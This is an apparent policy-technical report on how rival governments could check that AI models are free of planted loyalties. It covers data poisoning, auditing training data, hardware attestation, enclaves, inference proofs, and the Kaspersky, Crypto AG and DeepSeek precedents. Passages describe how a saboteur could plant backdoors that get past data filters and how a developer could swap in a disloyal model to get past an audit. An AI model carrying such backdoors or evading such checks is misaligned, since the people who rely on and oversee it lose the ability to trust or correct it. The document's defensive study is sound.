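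Writing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than secretly serving a foreign government, so planting a loyalty might take more than 250 documents. A disloyal developer could add as many as it needed. The result matters more for the inspector, because it shows that even a small part of the data can be dangerous.

OPEN-1B's published training data contains 332 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, an inspector who read a million at random would have about a 53% chance of seeing at least one. Screening the whole collection with software is more realistic. A filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand would leave about 332,000 for people to read. At 500 documents a day, one reader would finish in less than three years of working days, and any government could afford to pay for that.

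The filter doesn't have to be perfect, either. If it removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 100 would remain, which was too few to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But a saboteur who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents so that 250 remained.

Recognising the poisoned data is harder. An inspector could easily spot random words after a strange phrase, but would have much more trouble picking out several hundred ordinary-looking programs that all contain a subtle security flaw and mention the same ministry. The inspector would have to notice the pattern across the whole collection, for instance by checking whether code that mentions the inspecting state's agencies has more flaws than similar code that doesn't.

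Auditors are still better off with the training data and the weights than with the weights alone. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams that found the hidden objective had both. If someone later finds a backdoor, investigators can also search the training record for the trigger and see where the documents containing it came from. Finding it on a few public web pages would suggest an outside attacker, but if it were in a file that exists only on the developer's servers, the developer would have to explain how it got there.

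### Fully open models

A few developers already publish nearly everything an inspector would want. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released *OLMo* (2024) with its training data, its code, more than 500 checkpoints, and tools that show which data it was trained on at each step. The model's successor, *Olmo 3* (2025), has up to 32 billion parameters, and its release covers "every stage, checkpoint, datapoint, and dependency", including post-training. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre developed *Apertus* (2025), a fully open model from outside both rival countries.

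The Chinese or US government can download this material without permission and search it for mentions of its own officials, agencies and companies. It couldn't do the same for DeepSeek's models or Claude. But as Donaghy and colleagues point out, even a fully open developer could have trained on something it didn't publish without being detected, because nobody can repeat its training run exactly. Rerunning segments of the training and checking that the results match within a tolerance would probably reveal a large secret dataset, but not one of 250 documents.

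OPEN-1B closes that gap, but it performs worse than an OLMo 2 model of similar size that learned from ten times as much text, averaging 25.4 on a set of standard tests compared with 31.9. Donaghy and colleagues say they used less data partly because training was slow. They also accept that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, though the auditor can see what the model learned from.

Developers of the strongest models disclose far less. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) lists types of data such as books, academic papers and news, and says it left text written by language models out of the first stage of training. Readers cannot check this. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that commercial concerns make developers reluctant to reveal training records. How a developer chooses and cleans data accounts for much of the difference between a good model and a mediocre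 one, and publishing the data would also let authors and publishers look for their work in it.

A full training record is even more sensitive than Huawei's source code was, because a rival state that inspected it could build the model itself. American developers are unlikely to give China such a record, and the US government would probably forbid it.

As a compromise, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose only hashes at first, then supply the matching data and weights on a computer cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The inspectors could run their searches and replays there and leave with only the results. The two governments would have to agree on who builds the cluster, and each would worry that the other had tampered with the chips. The developer could instead rely on attestation, a signed record the chips produce of what they loaded, but then the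 inspecting state would have to trust the chipmaker.

A developer that refuses all of this today can still keep the option of agreeing later if it derives the random seed from its training data, saves the checkpoints and publishes their hashes as training goes on. This takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about the model. A developer that waits until a rival government asks can still hand over its files, but it can no longer prove that it didn't rewrite them.

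## Proving which model is running

An inspector can audit a model and still learn nothing about the one that answers a ministry's questions, because the developer may be serving a different model. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this kind of model swap. A developer could also swap the model for only some users, such as by giving one embassy a disloyal copy while the public gets the audited model.

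### When the state holds the weights

A state that runs an open-weight model itself can use a hash to rule out a swap. The inspectors hash the files they audited and record the result. Every computer that later loads the model hashes the files again and does not start the model if the result differs. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing a single weight changes about half of the bits. A developer would need roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a clean model and a disloyal one with the same hash, which is far beyond any computer.

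The hash should cover everything that shapes the answers, including the system prompt and the software that runs the model. xAI stopped Grok from looking up Elon Musk's views by editing the system prompt, and a hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same. Compressing the model also changes the hash, so an agency that wants a smaller version should compress the audited files itself and then test the result.

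### How a chip vouches for a hosted model

The customer of a hosted service has no files to hash. The developer can report a hash, but it controls the server, and it could easily write a program that prints the right hash whatever model is loaded. Attestation gives the job to a chip that the developer is not supposed to be able to reprogram. It works in six steps:

1. The chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip, in a form that nobody should be able to read out. It also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
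2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the firmware (the built-in software that runs first) before running it. Each program then hashes the next one before handing over control. The results go into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite.
3. The last program in this chain hashes the weights as it loads them.
4. The inspecting state sends a random number that it has never used before. Without this challenge, the developer could record one good reply and send it again after swapping the model.
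5. The chip signs a reply that contains the register, the hash of the weights, the random number, and a new public encryption key that belongs to the program running the model.
6. The state checks the signature and the chipmaker's certificate, and compares the hashes with those from its audit. It then encrypts its questions with the new key, so only the program that passed the check can read them.

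The encryption key stops an obvious trick. Without it, an honest machine could answer the challenge while another machine answered the questions.

The register in step 2 is what makes the chain hard to fake. Each time a component loads, the chip computes

new register = hash(old register, hash of the component)

so the final value depends on every component and on their order. A program that loads late can't erase the trace of a bad one that loaded before it.

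A matching hash is useful only if the state knows what the hashed program does. The state therefore needs the program's source code and a way to build an identical copy from it. Britain spent years trying to get this, known as binary equivalence, from Huawei. It should be much easier here, because the program only has to load a model and pass text in and out.

### Keeping the owner out of its own machine

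Attestation describes what a machine loaded, but the developer's staff might alter the model in memory afterwards. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, encrypts its memory, and blocks the machine's operating system from reading or changing its contents.

Some AI chips now have this feature, including Nvidia's H100. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research group FAR.AI, explains that the feature can prove that the expected model has been loaded and that nobody has tampered with the code. In 2025 the feature could not yet protect a model spread over several chips, as the largest models are. Nvidia has since advertised such protection for its Blackwell chips.

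An enclave can also keep users' text from the developer, since the text arrives encrypted and only the program inside can read it. This works only if the program doesn't store or forward the text, which the state can check in the source code. A hosted service that worked this way would offer evidence for the developer's claims that the audited model is the one in use and that users' data stays inside the enclave.

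### Attestable audits

The audit itself can take place in an enclave. A developer such as Anthropic doesn't want Beijing to see its weights, and Beijing needs to keep its test questions secret so that the developer can't train the next model to pass. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to run the test without revealing the weights or the questions to the other side.

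The enclave first proves, by attestation, which program it is running. The developer encrypts its weights for that enclave, and the auditor does the same with its test program and questions. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test, and releases a single overall score. It signs a statement that ties this score to the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. Later, when a user sends a question to the hosted model, another enclave loads the weights, stops if their hash doesn't match the one in the log, and signs each reply along with the audit score.

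Releasing only one result protects the developer's weights. A hostile auditor might write a test program that tries to smuggle them out, but a score such as "51.4%" can carry only a few bits, and a leading model's weights contain trillions. The same limit makes a failure hard to explain. If the model fails, the developer will want to see the questions, but the auditor will want to keep them secret for the next test.

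Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using Amazon's enclaves and 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The model was slow because the enclaves run on ordinary processors.

| | In the enclave | Same type of processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
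| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the extra cost over a GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, based on the prices in the table. Most of that difference comes from the slow processor, since adding the enclave roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with confidential computing could cost as little as five times the normal price.

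A government could afford even the slow version. An audit of 50,000 conversations with 500 tokens each, about the size needed to cover 25 suspected principals, would cost $1,450 in the enclave and $30 on the GPU. The audit would take 157 days on one enclave, but an auditor could rent a hundred and finish in two days.

The test score was lower because the model had to be compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit in the enclave's memory. The design lets an enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, so the developer can test the compressed version and serve the original. That may be good enough for a knowledge test, but it is risky when testing for hidden loyalties, because a backdoor might work in one version and not in the other.

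The prototype ran only question-and-answer tests. In principle, the test program could also examine the weights, which would let Beijing run something like Microsoft's trigger scanner on Claude without having a copy of the model. Anthropic would have to let the program read its weights, and Beijing would have to accept a very short report.

### When the developer owns the building

All of this assumes that the chip accurately reports what it is running and that nobody has extracted its key. Anyone who has the key can sign a statement that a model is running when it isn't.

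Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken protections of this kind. Intel and AMD have responded that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. Chipmakers have fixed some weaknesses with firmware updates, and because the signed reply shows which firmware is running, a state can refuse machines that lack the latest fixes. But the design by Schnabl and colleagues relies on encrypted memory to stop attackers who have physical access, which is more protection than the manufacturers promise.

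The exclusion is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents computers from Amazon mainly fears hackers and dishonest employees, and Amazon has little reason to attack its own machines with laboratory equipment. A rival state, however, would suspect the party that holds the machines. A developer that had planted a loyalty on its government's behalf could get help from that government's engineers and spend as long as it wanted alone with the hardware. Seals, cameras and inspectors in the data centre would make tampering harder.

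### The summons over Nvidia's H20

Locks and cameras don't protect against the chipmaker, which installs the keys. If it kept copies, it could sign a false report about any machine. It could also have built a hidden function into the chip.

China publicly raised the second possibility on 31 July 2025. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The regulator gave no technical evidence. It pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and to unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer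 argued that a built-in kill switch would be a gift to hackers. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told some suppliers to stop work on it.

Nvidia's denial has the same weakness as a developer's word. The proposals Beijing cited are also now closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require checks on whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to China. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 and that Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, whose final text is due in December.

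The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, and inspections at the customer's site could be enough, so the chips might not have to change. The strictest method is a location signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. The chip has to sign its reply with its own key, as in attestation, because otherwise another chip could reply in its place.

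The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 denial, because the company could be able to add a function without having secretly added it. Still, an official in Beijing could fairly conclude that American chips do what American law requires, which may soon include reporting to Americans.

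If Claude runs on Nvidia chips, Beijing can rely on attestation only if it trusts one American company to verify another's claims. Washington would have the same problem with a DeepSeek model on chips from Huawei, which it has spent more than a decade excluding from its networks. Attestation is probably good enough for a customer worried about a dishonest cloud company, but a rival government needs evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's chips.

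### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can provide evidence of which model is running. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then attaches to a reply a proof that those weights produced it. The state checks the proof on its own computers. Proving how a developer trained a large model is still impractical, but proving which weights produced a single reply takes much less computation, and the amount required has fallen sharply.

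Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) argues that output alone does not reliably show which model produced it. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter open-weight model. According to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100.

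Pogorelec (2026) reports the other computing times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The developer spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Checking one proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Depending on the load, producing the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

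The table compares FlashProve with three other systems. Tomer Solberg at MoonMath.ai developed Sable. Attestable is a company unrelated to Schnabl and colleagues' audits. The figures for Attestable and for zkLLM, an older system, come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The systems ran on different chips and models, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second, on one GPU | Size of the proof |
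|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 44 | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 | 4.6 to 8.3 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 17 billion used per token) | 110 | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |

A Sable proof costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request at public GPU prices, according to Solberg (2026, *Sable*). Proving the audit of 50,000 conversations would therefore cost about $390, less than it would cost in Schnabl and colleagues' slow enclave, and would not require trusting Amazon.

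Each system has limits. A Sable proof isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits an American agency that uses a Chinese open-weight model through a cloud company, but not a Chinese agency that uses Claude. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only the next token after a given stretch of text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard, which presumably leaves some room for tampering. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, adds that it would accept a truncated reply. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that Attestable is limited to about 16,000 tokens at a time.

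The proofs apply to a slightly altered version of the model. A proof needs exact arithmetic, without the rounding differences that make training hard to repeat, so Sable and FlashProve replace the original with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve the figure is 91% to 93%, depending on the text. The whole-number version may be just as useful, but the state should audit that version rather than the original, because it is the one the proofs cover.

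A state can check that its officials are using the model it audited without seeing the weights. It asks for a proof with every answer, both during the audit and when its officials use the model. If all the proofs match the same commitment, the same weights produced all the answers.

A state can ask the developer to prove a random sample of its replies. Proving one reply in every hundred would raise the developer's GPU bill by about 70% to 95%, compared with about 70 to 95 times for proving them all. The state should store all the replies, choose which ones to check only after receiving them, and treat a missing proof as a failure. If the developer used another model for 1% of the replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it swapped the model for a single important question, checking one reply in a hundred would have a 99% chance of missing the swap, so the state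 should always ask for proofs of the replies to its most sensitive requests.

The software could also have errors. Anthropic wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main guarantees, but Pogorelec notes that the company doesn't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match. The code is public, so Chinese cryptographers can look for errors or write their own program to check the proofs, whereas they couldn't inspect the inside of an Nvidia chip this way. A proof doesn't protect privacy, because the developer still reads every question.

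Faster methods check less of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to all of the model's internal activity and then reveals only the values along one path through the network, so each check covers only that path. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

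### Comparing answers with a reference copy

A state with its own copy of the model can compare the copy's answers with the hosted service's. The service doesn't have to cooperate or know about the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a statistical question of whether the service's answers come from the same distribution as the advertised model's.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes one way to check which model a service is running. For each question, the auditor takes one answer from the service and many from its own copy of the model, scores them all, and notes where the service's answer ranks. If the service is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If its answers cluster near the top or bottom over many questions, the two models differ in some way.

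The difference may be innocent, because a service can shift the ranks by adjusting how randomly the model picks its words or by adding its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test that tries to allow for such settings. The evaluation used 143,955 responses from real services, 26 of them honest. With only 200 requests, other tests that made the same allowances could not detect a service that swapped 10% of its answers.

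These tests are useful against a cloud company that saves money by serving a smaller model, but they are much weaker against sabotage. A disloyal copy that differs from the original only when its trigger appears will give the same answers to ordinary questions, and so produce the same ranks. Beijing also can't run these tests on Claude, because it has no reference copy. It could compare Claude's answers this month with those from the audit, but a legitimate update would also change them.

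### Hardware that both sides can check

Two governments that don't trust each other's chips could try to inspect them. They could feasibly check that all the chips in a shipment are alike. If 5% of a large shipment had been altered and the state took apart 60 chips at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided it could recognise the alteration. But a backdoor in the design would be in every chip, so comparing chips wouldn't reveal it, and no laboratory could work out what all 80 billion transistors in an H100 are for.

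The two sides could also run the same calculation on an American chip and a Chinese one and compare the results. A saboteur could get a false result past this check only if both chips produced the same false result, which is unlikely if rival countries made them. If the results differ, the two sides compare the state of the calculation at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a calculation with a million steps, 20 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the results differ, and that step is small enough to check on almost any computer. Xia and colleagues observe that such schemes work as long as one of the parties is honest.

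This requires chips from different makers to produce identical results, and recent work on repeatable training suggests they can. Both machines must also hold the weights, so a developer that keeps its weights private would have to put its model on a Chinese chip. Schnabl and colleagues point out the same trade-off for enclaves. Running an audit on several makers' hardware lets each party rely on the attestation it prefers, but a single broken enclave can leak the weights.

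The two sides might find it easier to build a simple device together than to check a complicated one. For example, a small recorder on the data centre's network cable could store a hash of everything that goes in and out. Inspectors would later pick some of the recorded traffic at random, have the developer supply the matching questions and answers, and rerun them on machines both sides trust. The recorder only has to copy and hash data, so it could use old, simple chips that each side's engineers can examine completely.

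None of this is ready for use between governments. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for verifying an AI treaty couldn't be deployed today. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) argues that research now would reduce the costs and security concerns of later agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Chinese researchers, examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

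### The right model can still be disloyal

Attestation and proofs of inference establish a model's identity. How much that is worth depends on the audit that came before. Suppose that *q* is the state's remaining suspicion of the audited model, *s* is the chance that the developer serves a different model without being caught, and the developer would only do this to serve a disloyal one. Then

chance that a disloyal model is answering = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

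| | Undetected swap 5% likely | Undetected swap 0.5% likely |
|---|---|---|
| After a good audit (*q* = 1.3%) | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| After a weak audit (*q* = 11.6%) | 16.0% | 12.0% |

Attestation removes most of the risk that the audited model has been swapped for another, which is most of the risk left after a good audit. It hardly helps after a weak audit, because the main risk is then the audited model itself. If the inspectors missed a backdoor, a valid signature confirms that the model with the backdoor is the one answering.

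The signatures may be more useful after something goes wrong. A ministry that catches a hosted model inserting a flaw into its code would normally have only a saved conversation as evidence, which the developer could call a forgery or blame on an intermediary. A signed reply, or one with a proof, would tie the flaw to particular weights. The developer would then have to explain how those weights came to behave that way.

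## Later updates, home-country law and inspection between rivals

A state's audit of a model covers only one version, even if the state can confirm that the audited weights are the ones answering its questions. The developer will soon replace that version, and by then the developer's government may have made demands of the developer.

Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of containing a hidden loyalty that the state's audit misses. With monthly updates, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With two updates a year, it is about 2%. This calculation assumes the versions' risks are independent, which suits a state that trusts the developer today but worries about who will pressure it next year. If the state instead doubts that the developer was ever honest, all the versions share that risk, and the chance of a missed loyalty grows more slowly with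 each update.

Once a ministry has downloaded a model to its own disk, no government order can change that copy. Customers of a hosted service lack this protection, so the law of the developer's country matters much more to them.

### What each government can demand

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Article 8 tells the agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests. Chinese officials cite Article 8 when foreigners object to Article 7.

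Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. In 2018, Huawei gave American regulators a legal opinion in which the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that no Chinese law lets the agencies order a manufacturer to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording of the law hardly matters if no independent court can stop the agencies. Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and would not do so, but a foreign customer has no way to enforce that promise.

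The main American surveillance law of this kind is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 and has renewed several times. It lets intelligence agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court reviews the rules each year but does not approve each target. The government counted about 290,000 targets in 2024. That year Congress expanded the law to cover almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Critics in the Senate feared that the change could reach nearly any business, while the Justice Department promised to use it narrowly.

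The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid warrant or order. Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

| | China's intelligence law | American surveillance and data laws |
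|---|---|---|
| Who must help | All organisations and citizens | Communications and computing companies under American jurisdiction |
| What they must provide | "Support", which the law does not define | Data, and the help needed to collect it |
| Who reviews the demand | No independent court | A special court reviews Section 702's yearly rules, and judges issue warrants for the contents of stored messages |
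| How a company can resist | It can complain to the authorities | It can go to court, sometimes in secret |

American companies have fought government orders in court, with mixed results. Yahoo challenged secret surveillance orders in 2007. The government threatened to fine it $250,000 a day, and Yahoo lost on appeal in 2008. Most of the documents from the case became public only in 2014. Apple did better in 2016, when it refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the government can force a company to change its product.

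An order to hand over prompts would make exfiltration lawful in the developer's home country. Chinese users of hosted American models have good reason to fear such an order, as do American users of DeepSeek. China's law is also vague enough to cover an order to train a model to favour the government, whereas the American laws deal with collecting data and give no clear power to demand such training. This difference gives Beijing only modest reassurance, because an American agency can still recruit an employee or act without the company's knowledge. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the National Security Agency intercepted American-made network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installed its own spying tools.

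### Kaspersky's move to Zurich

Kaspersky, the Moscow antivirus company, tried harder than most companies to overcome suspicion of its home country. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. DHS cited some Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, Russian laws that let the state compel the company to help, and the deep access that antivirus software has to a computer. It reads every file and may upload suspicious ones to its maker.

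American newspapers reported the next month that Israeli spies had watched Russian hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets. Kaspersky said that its program had uploaded secret American hacking tools from a home computer in 2014 because it detected them as malware, and that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete them. The upload fits either account, because antivirus software is supposed to collect malware.

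In October 2017 Kaspersky announced a "Global Transparency Initiative". The company opened a centre in Zurich in November 2018 where governments and business customers could read its source code, and later opened others. Visitors could also check that the version on sale came from that code, a test that took Huawei years to pass. By late 2020 Kaspersky had moved the processing of threat data from Europe, North America and several Asian countries to Zurich.

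Germany's cyber security agency warned against Kaspersky anyway in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The agency said the Russian state could force a Russian company to act against its will or exploit it without its knowledge, a concern Kaspersky could not have answered even if it were completely honest.

On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans, with updates to stop on 29 September. It cited Russia's jurisdiction over the company, the software's access to customer data, and Kaspersky's ability to install malicious code or withhold updates, and concluded that only a full ban would be enough. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on the "geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns" rather than an assessment of its products, and said it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify their security.

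Kaspersky had a point, because the department did not publish evidence of a backdoor. But the code reviews in Zurich could not resolve the department's concern. Antivirus software updates itself many times a day, and reviewing one version does not show what the next update will contain. In September 2024, as Kaspersky was leaving the American market, its software removed itself from many customers' computers and installed UltraAV, another company's product. Some customers said they had no warning. The change seems to have been an honest attempt to keep customers protected, but a malicious update could have arrived in the same way.

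### Crypto AG's Swiss address

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. They hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein and had the company sell many customers machines with weakened encryption. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. Journalists at the Washington Post and at German and Swiss broadcasters revealed the full story in 2020.

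Customers did become suspicious. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina concluded that its machines had exposed its secrets. The company sent an expert to Buenos Aires, who blamed an old speech scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the real owners, which shows how an honest employee can sincerely give customers a false assurance.

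The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they distrusted the company's Western connections. They had no proof of a flaw, but their suspicion was correct. Refusing a vendor because of its connections can therefore protect a state from a backdoor that its inspectors would miss. But this also gives an honest vendor no way to clear its name, and leaves the state to use its own products, which may be worse.

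Basing a company in a neutral country doesn't help a customer unless the customer also knows who owns the company, who designs the product and who can change it. American officials apparently don't regard a Swiss headquarters as sufficient either. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* reports that the first company they excluded under a 2018 law on risky suppliers was Acronis AG, a data-protection company based in Switzerland. That law grew out of the 2017 action against Kaspersky.

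### The order against DeepSeek

The DHS used the same law against DeepSeek. Its order bars civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove any they have, including other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department dated the order 24 July 2026 but made it public only in October. The order exempts national security systems, but AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* records an earlier law against using DeepSeek on intelligence systems.

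Most of the order's reasons concern jurisdiction. DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese agencies have broad legal access to private companies' infrastructure, and officials might type something sensitive into the app. The order also cites research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Its only claim about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

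The ban goes further than those reasons require. An agency that runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated machine sends nothing to China, but the order apparently still applies, since it covers products built on the models. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception and could propose other safeguards. If the period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

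DeepSeek would have trouble contesting the evidence because the council that recommends such orders can use non-public information, and companies have limited recourse afterwards (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The US government may therefore know more than it has published, but outsiders can't assess any evidence it withholds.

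Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and threatened "all necessary measures" if it substantively harmed China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). These replies address Washington's motives and do not help an agency decide whether the model is safe.

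Diplomacy affects how the United States treats DeepSeek. An interagency committee had approved putting the company on a trade blacklist, but the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions, according to OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, which relays a Reuters report. A developer in DeepSeek's position can't tell from such a decision whether better evidence about its model would make any difference.

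### The House committees and dependence

The two House committees that investigated Chinese models published their findings on 20 November 2026. Their announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), argues that American companies build Chinese models into their products because the models are cheap and good, and that Beijing can later raise the price or cut off the supply. The House Homeland Security Committee compares this with Huawei equipment and drones from the Chinese company DJI, which Americans also bought because they were affordable and worked.

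The investigators found that Chinese models are widely used. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

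The argument that Chinese models could become a second Huawei is weaker. The food delivery company DoorDash, which had deployed 25 Chinese model families, told the committees that replacing one of them could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Replacing Huawei's radio equipment, by contrast, has taken years and billions of dollars. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running it after the developer stops publishing new ones, if the licence allows this, though it would gradually fall behind.

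A government or developer could still cut off supply. A week before the DeepSeek order became public, Beijing proposed restricting exports of some advanced models, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). Chinese programmers who depend on Claude are more exposed to a cutoff, because Anthropic can block an account at any time.

The committees also cite the research on politically triggered flaws in code, which did not find a planted backdoor. They accept that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk that it sends information directly to China, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They still recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems, with a narrow waiver process. Their report has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

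| Action | Published evidence of hidden behaviour | Main stated concern |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on Kaspersky sales, 2024 | None | Russian jurisdiction over software with deep access |
| China's summons of Nvidia, 2025 | None | American proposals for tracking chips |
| China's warning about Claude Code, 2026 | Hidden location check, which Anthropic confirmed | Data leaving without consent |
| US order against DeepSeek, 2026 | None, though researchers found flaws in its app | Chinese jurisdiction and servers |
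| House report on Chinese models, 2026 | Studies of uneven code quality, with no proven sabotage | Dependence on Chinese developers |

Of the five cases, only the Chinese warning about Claude Code rested on hidden behaviour that the developer admitted, and that behaviour was in the software around the model. A clean audit of the weights wouldn't have answered the main concern in any of the five. A developer could address a customer's fear of dependence by granting a permanent licence and letting the customer keep a copy of the weights. To address fears about its home government, the developer would have to give up the power to change the model unilaterally.

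### An update that needs two signatures

One way to guard against backdoors in later updates is to freeze the version that the inspectors audited. The state's machines would load a new version only if both the developer and the inspectors had signed its hash. If the developer's government ordered it to add a backdoor, the developer could comply but couldn't install the altered version unless it passed an audit. The developer could explain this to its government, which might discourage the order.

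The ministry can enforce a freeze on a downloaded model by itself. For a hosted model, the developer would have to keep the old version running for that customer and keep proving that it had not swapped it for another, which costs money. Freezing also creates a security risk, because if researchers find a new way to hijack the model, the ministry has to wait for an audit before it gets the fix. The two sides could agree on a short emergency review, after which the new version would handle only routine work until the full audit is complete.

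Auditing an updated model should take less work than the first audit. If the developer made the update by training the old version further, it could give the inspectors a record of only that additional training, which they could rerun with a small fraction of the compute used for the original training. They could also compare the two versions' internal activity, topic by topic. But when the developer releases a model trained from scratch, which is when customers most want to upgrade, the inspectors have to start again.

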